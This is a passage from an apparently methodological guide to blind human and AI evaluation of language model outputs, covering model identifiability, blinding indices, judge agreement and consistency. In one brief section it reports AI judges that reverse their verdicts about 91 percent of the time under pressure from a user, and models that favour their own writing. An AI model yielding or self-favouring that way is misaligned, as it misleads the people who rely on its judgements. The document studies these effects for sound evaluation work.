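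An answer's length is a weaker clue to which model wrote it than its words are. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), a classifier given only the length was right 63 to 78 percent of the time, where guessing would score 50 percent. A classifier that counted how often each word appeared was right more than 90 percent of the time. The publisher's prompts often specify a length, which should make length much less useful as a clue.

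A model's answers can also identify it. When asked "Who are you?", all seven models with results in the same paper named their family or developer more than 90 percent of the time. Few publishing jobs would prompt such an answer, but a model's output may still include its maker's name or the date its training data ends. Arena filters out votes where a model's name appears in the conversation, and the colleague's search for names serves the same purpose.

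A judge who watches the answer arrive can use its speed as a clue to which model wrote it, since a model that reasons first may pause for a minute while a smaller one starts at once. The editor doesn't have this clue because they read only finished texts.

General-purpose models can now do much of this without special training. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models one story, news article or opinion piece at a time and asked which model had written it. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right developer for 98 percent of texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models' explanations relied partly on punctuation, associating curly quotation marks and a missing serial comma with GPT, spaces around dashes with Claude, and a mixture of curly and straight quotation marks with Gemini.

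They were very poor at naming the version, however. Claude Fable 5.2 named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026, usually naming an older model from the same developer instead. Sun and colleagues' classifier had a similar but less severe difficulty. It told pairs of different-sized Qwen2.5 models apart 63 to 86 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent or more for pairs of chat models from different developers. A publisher comparing two successive models from one developer is therefore more likely to keep the blind than one comparing models from different developers.

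The findings also suggest a quick check before the test. The colleague can give some of the cleaned outputs to a strong model, ask who wrote them and why, and look for clues that are easy to remove, such as an odd quotation mark. If the team plans to use an AI judge, it should assume that the judge may be able to identify which developer's model wrote each output, even when the instructions don't name the developer.

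### Can people recognise a model?

The accuracy of a classifier trained on 10,000 outputs is a poor guide to how well an editor can tell models apart. When Sun and colleagues trained theirs on only ten examples, its accuracy on a set of four models fell to about 40 percent, where chance is 25 percent. Research on people has mostly tested whether they can tell AI writing from human writing, which is a different task from telling two models apart.

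Ordinary readers are bad at telling machine-written text from human text. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) collected 2,318 judgments of news articles from 1,054 people and found that they couldn't reliably tell the two apart. Experience with language models makes a large difference. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) tested four people who rarely used language models for writing and five who often did. The inexperienced readers labelled 57 percent of the AI articles as AI, but also 52 percent of the human ones, so they were practically guessing. The experienced readers labelled 93 percent of the AI articles and 4 percent of the human ones as AI. They had no training, but had learned the signs from using the models, including overused words such as "vibrant" and "crucial". Their results hardly changed when another model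 paraphrased the articles.

Experience with one model doesn't always transfer to another. One of the five experts, who had never used Claude, identified 97 percent of GPT-4o's articles as AI-written and mistook no human articles in that batch for AI. In the batch with Claude's articles, the same expert identified only 80 percent of the AI articles and mistook 30 percent of the human ones for AI. Three other experts who were new to Claude didn't have this problem.

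There is little direct evidence on whether people can tell models apart. In *AI for evidence-based treatment recommendation in oncology*, three cancer specialists rated answers from five models after the researchers had removed names, metadata and formatting, and none reported recognising a model. But the sample was small, and a lack of reports is weaker evidence that they couldn't tell the models apart than a failed attempt to identify them would be.

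A person who helped build one of the models is probably the most likely to recognise it, because they have read far more of its output than anyone else and know which habits its latest training was meant to change. As a loose parallel, *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025) reports that models identify members of their own family much more accurately than they identify other models. A builder also has a stake in the result, so the team should find another judge.

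The publisher's editor has a milder version of the same problem. After months of daily work with the incumbent, the editor may recognize its phrasing and so identify the candidate by elimination. A judge from another department would be less likely to recognize the incumbent but might know less about book descriptions.

### The cost of removing style

The obvious remedy is to remove whatever identifies the models, but this can also remove some of the differences being judged. In August 2025, OpenAI had just replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and many users complained that the new model was cold, terse and robotic. An anonymous developer built a public website where visitors could compare the two without names over 5, 10 or 20 rounds. The developer instructed both models to give short answers without formatting, because otherwise it was "too easy to see which one is which" (VentureBeat, 2025).

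The instruction to be brief probably helped hide which model wrote each answer, but it also removed much of what people were arguing about. GPT-4o's admirers liked its warm, expansive manner, and brief answers can't be expansive. The site compared the models' writing under an instruction that few of the complaining users would have given.

A slight majority of the users who posted their results preferred GPT-5. But people may be more inclined to post a result that surprises them or proves them right, so these reports can't show which model visitors to the site preferred overall.

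Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations, compared the same two models, GPT-4o and GPT-5, with their style left in. It paid 490 people to hold 850 conversations on personal topics, such as venting or asking for sensitive advice. The participants preferred GPT-4o in 48 percent of conversations and GPT-5 in 43 percent, and called the rest ties. If the models were equally popular, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in eight, though Surge AI describes the result as a clear preference.

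The two tests used different people and different prompts, so the opposite result can't safely be attributed to style. Surge AI's blind was probably also weaker. The answers appeared on screen as the models wrote them, GPT-4o used a lot of emojis, and GPT-5 often ended with a similar offer to do more. Evaluators who had followed the dispute could have guessed which model was which, and Surge AI lists no question asking them to guess.

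Some researchers edit the outputs by hand instead of changing the prompt. For *AI in the Hot Seat*, a comparison of seven models with five doctors, a cardiologist removed disclaimers and conversational filler from the models' answers without changing the medical content. The researchers also told the evaluators that all twelve respondents were trainee doctors, so the evaluators had no reason to try to spot the models. Removing filler suits a test of medical knowledge, but it would suit the publisher less well, because an editor who has to delete filler from every summary has good reason to prefer a model that doesn't write any.

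Stripping style may not hide which model wrote a response. When Sun and colleagues told four models to write plain text without formatting, their classifier's accuracy at identifying the model fell only from 96 to 91 percent. With a limit of 100 words, it was 93 percent. A human reader may rely more on visible formatting than a classifier does, so removing it could improve the blind more than these figures suggest, but the team can't count on that.

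A sensible compromise is to remove only the differences that would disappear in normal use. The publisher's typesetting software already converts quotation marks, dashes and bold type to house style, so the colleague can convert them before the test without making it less relevant. Sentence length, tone and the order of ideas reach the reader, so they should stay, even if the editor sometimes recognises a model by them.

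### Testing the blind

Removing names doesn't guarantee that an evaluation is blind, and *The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool*, a 2026 checklist for studies of medical language models, asks researchers to report whether their blinding worked. Yet of the 142 healthcare evaluations in the review *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, only 41 reported using blinding, and 80 gave no information about it.

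The usual check is to ask the judge which output came from the candidate. After the last verdict, the editor goes back through the 60 pairs and records a guess for each one. Asking after every verdict would be quicker, but it would encourage the editor to hunt for clues in the next pair. The colleague should spread the work over several sessions, because Loth and colleagues found that their readers became less accurate after about 30 texts.

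Suppose 42 of the 60 guesses are correct, or 70 percent. If p is the share of correct guesses, a simple blinding index is

2p − 1 = 2 × 0.70 − 1 = 0.40

The index is 0 when the judge does no better than chance, 1 when every guess is right and −1 when every guess is wrong. The team would expect a value of 0.40 if the editor recognised 24 pairs and guessed at random on the other 36, getting 18 of those right. Someone who guessed at random on every pair would get 42 or more right about once in 750 tests, a one-sided p-value near 0.001. The size of the leak is less certain than its existence, since the 95 percent confidence interval for the index runs from about 0.15 to 0.60.

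Medical researchers call this Bang's blinding index and calculate it separately for each treatment group. They disagree about how high it can be before the blinding has failed. A trial of chiropractic treatment, *Between-group differences in resting-state functional connectivity within the brain’s extended triple-network*, accepts values up to 0.30 as successful blinding. A study of acupuncture trials, *Does different information disclosure on placebo control affect blinding and trial outcomes?*, counts 0.20 as a failure, so the editor's 0.40 is too high by either standard.

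The result also depends on which index is used. If every patient guesses wrong, Bang's index is −1, which suggests that something has systematically misled them. James's index, an older measure, gives the same data a perfect score, as a worked example in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* shows.

The result can also be distorted if the coin toss puts the candidate on one side more often than the other. If the candidate was on the left in 36 of 60 pairs, an editor who always answered "left" would be right 60 percent of the time and score 0.20 without knowing which output was the candidate's. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* offers a measure that avoids this. Here it would be the rate at which the editor says "left" when the candidate is on the left, minus the rate at which they say "left" when it is on the right, so an editor who always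 says "left" would score zero.

The editor should have to guess even when unsure, and can record any doubt in a confidence rating next to each guess. In a small surgical trial described in *A mixed methods approach to assess the reliability of a test*, researchers first let patients answer "don't know" and then made those patients choose. The blinding index rose from 0.15 to 0.38 in one group and fell from 0.31 to 0.08 in the other, so the patients who had answered "don't know" held a mix of correct and incorrect beliefs.

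### When a correct guess isn't a leak

Suppose the editor can't tell which model wrote which output but assumes that newer models are better, and so guesses that the candidate wrote every output the editor preferred. The candidate won 30 of the 48 decisive comparisons, so 30 of those guesses are correct. Guessing at random on the 12 ties adds about six more. The total is about 36 correct guesses out of 60, which gives an index of about 0.20. That fails the stricter medical standard even though the blind held perfectly.

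The same thing happens in medicine. In *Efficacy and target engagement of dopamine agonist pramipexole for anhedonic depression*, patients were asked to explain their guesses, and 20 of the 26 who correctly guessed that they had received a placebo mentioned that they hadn't improved. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* reports that the CONSORT guidelines, the main reporting standard for trials, no longer call for tests of blinding because such tests can't reliably distinguish a failed blind from a hunch about whether the treatment works.

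The editor's test has an advantage here. A patient makes one guess about one treatment, while the editor makes 60, some about outputs they liked and some about outputs they didn't. The hunch that "better means newer" produces wrong guesses whenever the incumbent wins, so the team can look at those cases separately. An invented breakdown of the 42 correct guesses could look like this:

| Editor's verdict | Comparisons | Correct identity guesses |
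|---|---|---|
| Candidate better | 30 | 24 (80%) |
| Incumbent better | 18 | 10 (56%) |
| Tie | 12 | 8 (67%) |

When the candidate won, the editor guessed 80 percent of the time that the preferred output was the candidate's. When the incumbent won, the editor guessed the same in 8 of 18 cases, or 44 percent. These shares would be about equal if the editor were relying on a hunch alone, with only the preference to go on. The difference suggests that the editor was also picking up real clues. The total of 42 correct guesses suggests the same, because an editor relying on hunches and coin tosses would have less than a 1 percent chance of reaching it.

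Identical pairs are another check because they contain no clue about which model produced which output. If the editor still usually attributes the preferred output to the candidate, that shows how strong the hunch is.

The editor's written reasons for a guess help most. If the reason is "better summary", the team can keep the verdict. If it is "it always starts like that", the editor has recognised a model, and the team now knows which habit to look for.

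Recognizing an answer's source doesn't necessarily bias the rating. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), participants who could tell a therapist's answers from a model's didn't rate them significantly differently from participants who couldn't. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, however, all three physicians evaluating the answers could reliably pick out ChatGPT's, and they warned that this might have led to confirmation bias. They had also written the paper, so they knew the study's purpose.

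The team can estimate how much a leak could have shifted the win rate. Suppose the models are equal and the editor recognised 40 percent of the pairs. If the editor's bias were as strong as the one that produced a 77 percent preference for a "new" label, the candidate would win 0.4 × 77 + 0.6 × 50, or about 61 percent, which is close to the observed 62.5 percent. With the much smaller bias typical of medical assessors, about 0.2σ, the candidate would win 53 percent, and the leak would not explain most of its lead.

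If the larger figure is plausible, the team should repeat the test. The colleague should remove the clues that the editor named, draw fresh prompts and, if possible, find a judge who hasn't used the incumbent. The team shouldn't just delete the pairs that the editor guessed correctly. The editor guessed many of those from quality, and the candidate won 24 of the 34 decisive ones, so deleting them would turn its 30–18 lead into a 6–8 loss.

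### ABX and triangle tests

A team can also check whether the judge can tell the models apart before asking which is better. Two procedures from sound and food testing check this directly.

In an ABX test, the judge reads an output labelled A from one model and an output labelled B from the other. The judge then reads a third output, X, and says which model wrote it. A judge who guesses will be right about half the time, so 15 or more correct answers out of 20 would be good evidence that the judge can recognize a difference in voice. X has to be a newly generated text, perhaps an answer to another prompt, because a copy of A or B would make the task trivial.

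In a triangle test, the judge reads three outputs, two from one model and one from the other, and picks the odd one out. A judge who guesses is right a third of the time, and 11 correct answers out of 20 would be similar evidence. The judge doesn't need to know how the outputs might differ, which helps when nobody knows what the new training has changed.

Both tests make the judge choose, which avoids a problem with asking whether a text came from a given model. A cautious person will say "no" more often than a bold one with the same ability. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) deals with this by measuring sensitivity, the ability to tell two sources apart, separately from the tendency to give one answer. Measured by sensitivity, people could distinguish human answers from those of GPT-4 and GPT-5 better than chance, and GPT-5 did better than people.

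A high score on either test suggests that hiding the names won't be enough to keep the blind. It isn't evidence that one model is better, since a judge could get every answer right from the spacing of the dashes. A low score is reassuring about the blind, but it doesn't prove that the judge has no preference. Under Thurstone's model, a judge who picks the better source in 76 percent of direct comparisons would find the odd one out in only about 42 percent of triangle tests with the same two sources, compared with 33 percent by guessing.

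A judge learns what each model's writing sounds like by taking the ABX test, so the editor should take it after the 60 comparisons, or a colleague with similar experience should take it beforehand.

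## What makes a human judge worth trusting?

When blinding works, the verdict depends only on the two texts and the person reading them, who may still be a poor judge. A trustworthy judge should be competent at the task, have no stake in the result, judge consistently from one day to the next, and value the same qualities as the people the model serves.

A judge can meet some of these conditions and fail others. A poet might judge prose well but overlook what persuades someone to buy a thriller. A colleague who urged the director to pay for the candidate has a stake in it, and may recognise its writing even when the outputs are blinded. The publisher's editor knows the readers and has nothing to gain, but might prefer one description on Monday and the other on Friday. The team can test competence and consistency directly. It has to ask judges whether they have a stake, and it can check relevance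 by giving some of the same pairs to a few readers.

### Does experience make a good judge?

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein started from opposite views of expert intuition. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options, while Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which intuition failed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that an intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to predict and the person has had a chance to learn its patterns. *Naturalistic Decision-making or Algorithmic Practice* (2009), a summary of their article, says that learning these patterns takes practice and rapid feedback. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler describe a consensus among researchers that such expertise develops only under specifiable conditions.

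Nurses in neonatal intensive care appear to meet both conditions, because infections produce recurring signs and later tests show whether a suspicion was right. Some nurses could detect a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how.

As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would do. The training school's results showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. Confidence is therefore a poor guide to accuracy, and the publisher shouldn't choose an editor by how certain they sound.

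Judging model outputs only partly meets the two conditions. An editor who suspects a factual error can check the book within a minute. An editor learns house style from colleagues' corrections, which arrive within days. But sales figures arrive months later and also depend on the cover, the price and the reviews, so an editor gets little usable feedback on whether a description attracts readers.

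The patterns can also change. Smooth prose from a human writer often reflects care, but a model can write smoothly about a plot it has got wrong. An editor who has learned one model's typical mistakes may not know where to look for the next model's.

The team can partly solve this by asking a question on which the editor gets feedback. The editor works on drafts every day but has rarely been able to check a sales forecast, so "Which draft would you rather finish editing?" is a better question than "Which description will sell more copies?" A practice round can also help if a colleague then checks the facts in both outputs and points out any errors the editor missed.

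### How often do experts agree?

An overall verdict can't be checked against an answer key, so researchers often measure whether experts agree with each other. Experts who agree may still share a mistake, but if they often disagree, one expert's verdict is a poor guide to another's.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) measured how often experts agree when judging real professional work. It used tasks such as preparing legal documents and financial forecasts, drawn from 44 occupations. Experts from the relevant occupation read each request with its reference files, then ranked unlabelled work by models and by a human professional. Each comparison took over an hour on average, yet the experts agreed with each other only 71 percent of the time, counting a tie against a win as half an agreement.

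A little algebra shows what this means for a single judge. Suppose that most experts would prefer one of the two pieces of work, and that each expert picks it with probability q. Two experts agree if both pick it or both miss it, so

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

An agreement of 0.71 implies that q is about 0.82. A single expert would disagree with the majority in nearly one comparison out of five, after an hour's work. This estimate ignores ties and treats every pair as equally difficult, but experts are probably almost unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on others.

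Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's. This is partly because lopsided win rates raise chance agreement. If a model wins only 20 percent of comparisons, two experts voting at random in those proportions would agree 68 percent of the time. Recognisable style could also have raised agreement. Patwardhan and colleagues did not change the style of the outputs, and xAI's model Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Experts who recognised AI work and disliked it would agree for reasons unrelated to quality.

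The same arithmetic matters for *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, a study by Salinas, Frieders and colleagues that Stanford published in May 2026. Sixteen professors of contract law from 14 American law schools wrote short answers to questions that students might ask after class. They then made 2,918 blinded choices between pairs of answers, picking the one they would rather give a student. At least one answer in each pair came from Gemini 2.5 Pro or NotebookLM, both Google systems. The professors never judged their own answers and could not call a tie.

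The models won 75 percent of their comparisons with professors, and each of the 16 judges chose them at least 56 percent of the time. If the judges had a stake, it was probably in their own profession, so their preference for the models is harder to dismiss than the same preference from Google's employees would be.

The professors' agreement with each other was less impressive. When two professors judged the same pair of answers, one from Gemini and one from a colleague, they agreed about 77 percent of the time on legal policy, 68 percent on particular cases and statutes, and 65 percent on both legal doctrine and hypothetical cases. Salinas and colleagues take these figures as evidence of a shared professional standard because they exceed the lowest agreement that the models' win rate allows. The agreement expected by chance is a stricter benchmark. Two professors who each chose Gemini 76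 percent of the time, whatever the answers said, would agree on 0.76² + 0.24², or about 64 percent of pairs, and only the agreement on legal policy is clearly higher than that.

Another result is better evidence of a shared standard. Professors were more likely to choose a colleague's answer over a model's when the other judges had rated that colleague's work highly.

The professors whose own answers won most often were not noticeably better at recognising good answers by others. With only 16 judges, a modest link between the two skills could have gone undetected, but the publisher shouldn't assume that its best writer is also its best judge.

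The relevance of the professors' judgments is a separate question. Of the 60 professors invited, 16 accepted, and they came disproportionately from top-ranked law schools. They also judged what they would like to tell students, which is not the same as what helps students learn.

### Why do experts agree on facts but not on quality?

Experts agree far more often when the question is narrow. For *MKA*, a Google DeepMind test of AI on professional tasks involving drawings, charts and scans, Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026) had three experts mark one piece of work from each of 50 tasks. The experts didn't know which model had produced the work, and they marked it against a list of pass/fail criteria, such as whether a calculated value fell within a stated tolerance. They agreed 99.8 percent of the time by the formula that Patwardhan and colleagues used.

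Singh and colleagues expected nearly unanimous agreement because their criteria are factual and state the correct answer. They left the less important criteria out of this part of the study, so agreement on minor points of formatting could be lower.

To reach an overall verdict, a judge must also decide how much each quality matters. Two editors can agree that one book description has 148 words and gives away the ending, while the other has 171 words and doesn't. One editor may still choose the first because it fits the space, and the other may choose the second because it doesn't spoil the book. In *MKA*, the experts who wrote the tasks had already given each criterion a weight from 1 to 5, which removed this source of disagreement among the markers.

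Careful judges can disagree about an overall verdict. They can also agree almost perfectly when they score a list of criteria, but the list may still fail to capture quality. For example, three editors can agree exactly on the length of a description that is dull.

Financial analysts also disagree most where they have to use the most judgement. In *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) took spreadsheets in which different professionals had valued the same company, and graded one analyst's figures as if another's were the answer key. The median score was 0.33 out of 1. Analysts matched on the risk-free interest rate, which they can look up, in 66 percent of pairs, but on the company's overall discount rate, which takes more judgement, in only 13 percent. These percentages are only roughly comparable because the grading allowed a different margin of error for each quantity.

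Editors can record a few factual checks alongside each verdict. If two editors disagree about whether a summary names the right murderer, one of them has misread something, and a colleague can check who is right. If they agree on every check but prefer different summaries, the publisher has to decide whose priorities to follow.

### Does a choice always express a preference?

Even a competent judge may pick an answer without much preference. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people notice when someone changes their choice. Fifty online workers each read 20 pairs of AI answers and picked the better one in each pair. They then explained half of their choices on a page that showed only the selected answer. In four cases per person, the page showed the rejected answer instead, under a heading that said the worker had selected it. Workers failed to notice 91 percent of the 200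 swaps.

Many then defended the wrong answer. One worker had chosen an explanation of how the name "morning star" passed from the planet Venus to Lucifer. After the swap, the worker praised an answer that called Lucifer a planet, describing its information as "specific and accurate".

This result is better evidence about people's memory of their choices than about the choices themselves. The workers chose with both answers in front of them, and an ordinary preference test records that choice. A person can have a good reason for choosing a text and fail to recognise it a few seconds later, especially when both texts are short and unfamiliar. Some of the explanations matched the original choice, and 40 percent of the workers showed some awareness of the swaps. The pairs were also hard to choose between, since the workers agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56 percent of the time,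 when guessing would give 50 percent.

Wu responds that hidden awareness makes no difference to AI developers, who collect only the recorded choice. This response would matter if ordinary tests often recorded the wrong choice, but in this experiment the swap caused the error.

The experiment weakens the case for relying on a judge's explanations, because people who can explain a choice they never made can presumably also invent reasons for one they did make. The editor should write down reasons while both texts are still visible, and the team should give more weight to a verdict the editor repeats than to one the editor explains well.

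Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that some of the ratings developers use to train models express no preference at all. Survey researchers use the term "non-attitude" for an answer from someone who has no opinion but has to say something. In one dataset, a person rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.

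Other ratings express preferences that people construct on the spot. Asked to rate a neutral answer about whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model, one person scored it 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it could seem either balanced or evasive. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish these constructed preferences from mistakes, such as misreading an answer, and from genuine preferences, which stay much the same over time and when someone rewords the question.

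They examined 44 cases in which someone had given identical content scores at least 15 points apart, and classed 57 percent of them as non-attitudes, meaning ratings with no real opinion behind them. They chose these cases for their inconsistency, so the figure doesn't estimate how common non-attitudes are among all ratings. When the same person rated two nearly identical exchanges in that dataset, the scores were at least 15 points apart about 20 percent of the time.

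Ghafouri and colleagues themselves think that choices between clearly better and worse answers are probably based on stable preferences. Their evidence also consists of scores, and a person's use of a 100-point scale can drift while their order of preference stays the same. Few people have strong views on a greeting, but an editor who must publish one of two descriptions has reason to care which it is, and can call a tie if they don't.

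The objection is stronger when judges can't call ties, as in the law professors' study. If indifferent judges choose at random, their votes pull the win rate towards 50 percent without favouring either model, but their choices may not be random. In a second dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent people rated requests as less harmful, by an average of 13 points out of 100. Removing the least consistent people changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of requests. A team should therefore measure judges' consistency instead of assuming that inconsistent votes cancel out.

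### Why is one judge not a population?

Even a perfectly consistent editor has personal tastes that bias every verdict in the same direction. Adding more prompts measures that editor's preferences more precisely, but doesn't show what anyone else prefers.

Statisticians separate the effect of the judge from other sources of error with a model that *How Far Are We?* (2026), a comparison of AI and human experts in mathematical modelling, sets out for scores:

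Y = μ + α + β + ε

Here Y is the score that one judge gives one item, and μ is the overall average. The term α is the effect of the item, β is the effect of the judge, and ε is whatever remains, including the judge's inconsistency. For a preference test, Y can be 100 when the candidate wins and 0 when it loses, so that μ is its true win rate as a percentage. If J judges each read the same P prompts, the error variance of the observed win rate is

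σ²(judge)/J + σ²(prompt)/P + σ²(remainder)/(J × P)

Adding prompts shrinks the second and third terms but not the first, which stays at its full size if there is only one judge.

Suppose that equally qualified editors would arrive at different win rates even if each judged an unlimited number of prompts, and that these rates have a standard deviation of 8 points. When two models are close, and ignoring ties, a single win or loss has a standard deviation of about 50 points, which includes variation from the prompt and all other remaining sources. With one judge and P prompts, the standard error is then √(8² + 50²/P). This is the typical distance between the observed and true win rates, and it is about 10.3 points with 60 prompts and 8.3 points with 600. Using ten times as many prompts reduces the error by only 2 points, and no number of prompts would bring it below 8.

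More judges help much more. In this table, each judge reads different prompts.

| Judges | Prompts per judge | Total verdicts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 10.3 points |
| 1 | 600 | 600 | 8.3 points |
| 5 | 12 | 60 | 7.4 points |
| 5 | 120 | 600 | 4.1 points |

Five editors who read 12 pairs each give a better estimate of what editors in general prefer than one editor who reads 600.

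The standard deviation of 8 points is assumed, but plausible. It would typically put the lowest of 16 judges about 14 points below the average. Among the law professors, the judge least favourable to the models was 20 points below the median, though part of that gap is chance and part comes from differences in the answers each professor saw.

The judge term matters only if the result has to apply to people other than this editor. If only this editor will use the new model, the team wants to know that editor's preference, and the standard error with 60 prompts is about 6.5 points. If the whole office will use it, or if the editor stands in for the book's readers, the larger standard error, which includes the judge term, applies.

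Researchers who ignore judges' individual habits can badly underestimate how many judges they need. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), the best number of raters for one dataset of safety ratings rose from 40 to 100 once the analysis accounted for how each rater behaved across items. For a dataset on toxic language, a similar change raised the number from 9 to 20.

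### How can a team qualify a judge?

Before the real test, a team can give a possible judge some pairs where the better text is already known. For example, a colleague copies 20 sound summaries and adds one serious fault to each copy, such as a wrong date or a missing plot twist. The judge sees each original beside its faulty copy, in random order, without knowing that they are being tested.

The pass mark should depend on how serious a missed error would be. If judges must spot 18 of 20 faults to pass, one who spots 95 percent of such faults will pass about 92 percent of the time, and one who spots 80 percent will pass about 21 percent of the time. The test faults should resemble those that models make, since a judge who catches a misspelt title may still miss an invented quotation.

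Lu and colleagues provide some evidence that a well-designed test can separate levels of skill. They asked 55 people to build financial models and scored the results using fixed checks, written criteria judged by AI, and ranges from professional practice. Senior analysts averaged 88.3 out of 100, junior analysts 66.0 and finance students 43.2. But the test measured how well people did the work, and the law professors' results suggest that this skill may not go together with skill at judging, so a test for judges should have them judge work.

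To test a judge's taste, which known-answer items can't do, the publisher could use pairs on which several experienced editors have independently agreed. A judge who often disagrees with the editors may have defensible taste, but not the taste the publisher wants to represent.

Repeated judgments of the same item measure a judge's consistency. Kahneman and Klein illustrate why consistency matters with a study by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg, who asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients from the results of a personality test. He then built a simple statistical formula to imitate each clinician. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because a formula gives the same answer every time it receives the same results.

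The editor could judge 20 of the real pairs again two weeks later, with the sides swapped. The team can then compare how often the editor repeats their own verdicts with how often they agree with a colleague. If the editor repeats 90 percent of verdicts but agrees with the colleague on only 70 percent, the two probably have different tastes, and the team needs more judges. If both figures are about 70 percent, the editor's own inconsistency could explain most of the disagreement, and clearer instructions or shorter sessions may help. Twenty repeats give only a rough estimate, so one or two changed verdicts aren't enough reason to reject an editor.

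### When can an AI judge stand in for an expert?

An AI judge is useful when it agrees with experts about as often as they agree with each other. To measure this, a team needs at least two experts and the AI judge to read the same pairs of responses. With only one expert, the team can't tell whether 70 percent agreement is excellent or poor, because that depends on how often a second expert would have agreed with the first.

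The AI judge in *GDPval* agreed with experts 65.7 percent of the time, fairly close to the 70.8 percent rate at which experts agreed with each other. A test of 60 pairs would be too small to detect that gap, because an agreement rate near 70 percent would have a standard error of about 6 points. The AI judge also did less well on work by the stronger OpenAI models. It was based on OpenAI's GPT-5, and models often favour their own writing, so a team should choose an AI judge from a developer that made neither the incumbent nor the candidate.

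On the pass/fail criteria in *MKA*, the AI judge agreed with experts 96.2 percent of the time, compared with about 58 percent expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.91. But the AI judge passed 7 percent of the criteria that most experts had failed. If the publisher used it to check for factual errors, those false passes would matter more than the overall agreement.

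Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model, did even better on the law professors' comparisons, matching the majority of the other judges about as often as the most typical professor did. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the models' answers usually won. An AI judge that always preferred the model's answer would have matched the majority in roughly three quarters of the comparisons between a model and a professor. A publisher choosing between two models needs to know how well an AI judge does when both outputs come from models.

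How closely AI judges agree with people also depends heavily on the task. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 models with human judges on 20 datasets. The best models agreed closely with people about whether an answer followed instructions, but hardly at all about medical safety. On graded scales, all the models agreed more with non-experts than with experts. Those models are long out of date, but the paper's advice to test an AI judge on the task at hand still holds.

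AI judges can also change their choices under pressure. Wu told 13 models that the answer they had rejected was much better and asked them to reconsider. The typical model switched about 91 percent of the time. Newer models may be harder to sway, but the instructions to an AI judge should still not hint at the result the team hopes for.

An AI judge that passes these tests still has biases that more prompts won't average out. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) measured this by varying the model, the wording of its instructions and the format of its answers. The reliability coefficient would be 1 if scores depended only on the person being assessed. It was 0.11 for a single combination of model, wording and format, and 0.53 when scores were averaged over all the combinations. A team that relies on AI judges should therefore use several, from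 different developers and with differently worded instructions.

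## What does preference measure well, and what does it miss?

A blinded verdict from a competent, consistent judge shows which of two texts that person prefers. This works well for judging a book description, but it is less useful for finding out whether the description is accurate or how the model will behave on its thousandth request.

### What goes into an overall verdict

A list of checks covers only the faults that somebody anticipated. Suppose the publisher checks each description for length, the correct title and factual errors, and the candidate describes a picture book for four-year-olds in the tone of a legal notice. The description passes every check, but the editor would choose the other description at once. The team would also learn from the editor's written reason about a fault it hadn't known to look for.

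An overall preference also reflects how the text will be used. An editor who knows where the text will appear can treat twenty extra words as a serious fault on a full back cover but a minor one on a website. Nobody has to assign weights to length and tone in advance.

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports a study in which 23,404 people in Britain and the United States compared 28 models. The study is part of HUMAINE, a project run by Prolific, a company that recruits paid participants for research and employs all three researchers. Each participant picked a topic and chatted with two unnamed models at once, sending every message to both. After at least three turns (the median was six), the participant chose the better model or called a tie on four qualities: task performance, communication style, how smoothly the conversation went, and trust, ethics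 and safety. They also named an overall winner. Each session took about 15 minutes.

Participants called a tie in only 10 percent of overall verdicts but 65 percent of verdicts on trust. Petrova and colleagues say the models may be about equally trustworthy, or ordinary conversations may rarely test trust. If the second explanation is right, a model can win overall without anyone learning much about whether it deserves trust. An editor who called ties on trust 65 percent of the time would reach only about 21 decisive verdicts on it from 60 prompts. A team that cares about trust should write prompts that test it, such as a request to summarise a book that doesn't exist.

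Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall in HUMAINE but only 13th on HELM, a collection of automatic benchmarks. The participants may have valued qualities that the benchmarks don't measure, or missed errors that lower a model's HELM score.

### Can a program predict the choice?

If software could predict which answer people prefer, a team could score outputs without an editor. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, which covers results up to June 2026, describes several attempts to predict preferences using 50,769 decisive votes on 51 models. The predictors used each conversation's length, structure, hedging and flattery, along with quality scores from AI judges. The best ones picked the winner about 66 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Having an AI judge read both sides of the conversation and name the winner changed the accuracy by about one percentage point. The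 predictors did well when one model was clearly better and badly when the two were close.

Prolific doesn't know what accounts for the other third. The participants may have responded to real qualities that the predictors missed, or they may have made choices they would reverse a week later, which no program can predict. Telling these apart would require the same people to judge the same conversations twice, which Prolific plans to arrange. It guesses that close calls depended on things like whether an answer fitted the person's circumstances. But when it had a model propose such features and scored them without revealing the winner, prediction got 1.4 points worse. The 66 percent ceiling is therefore a good reason not to replace the editor with a formula, but some of what the formula misses could be noise.

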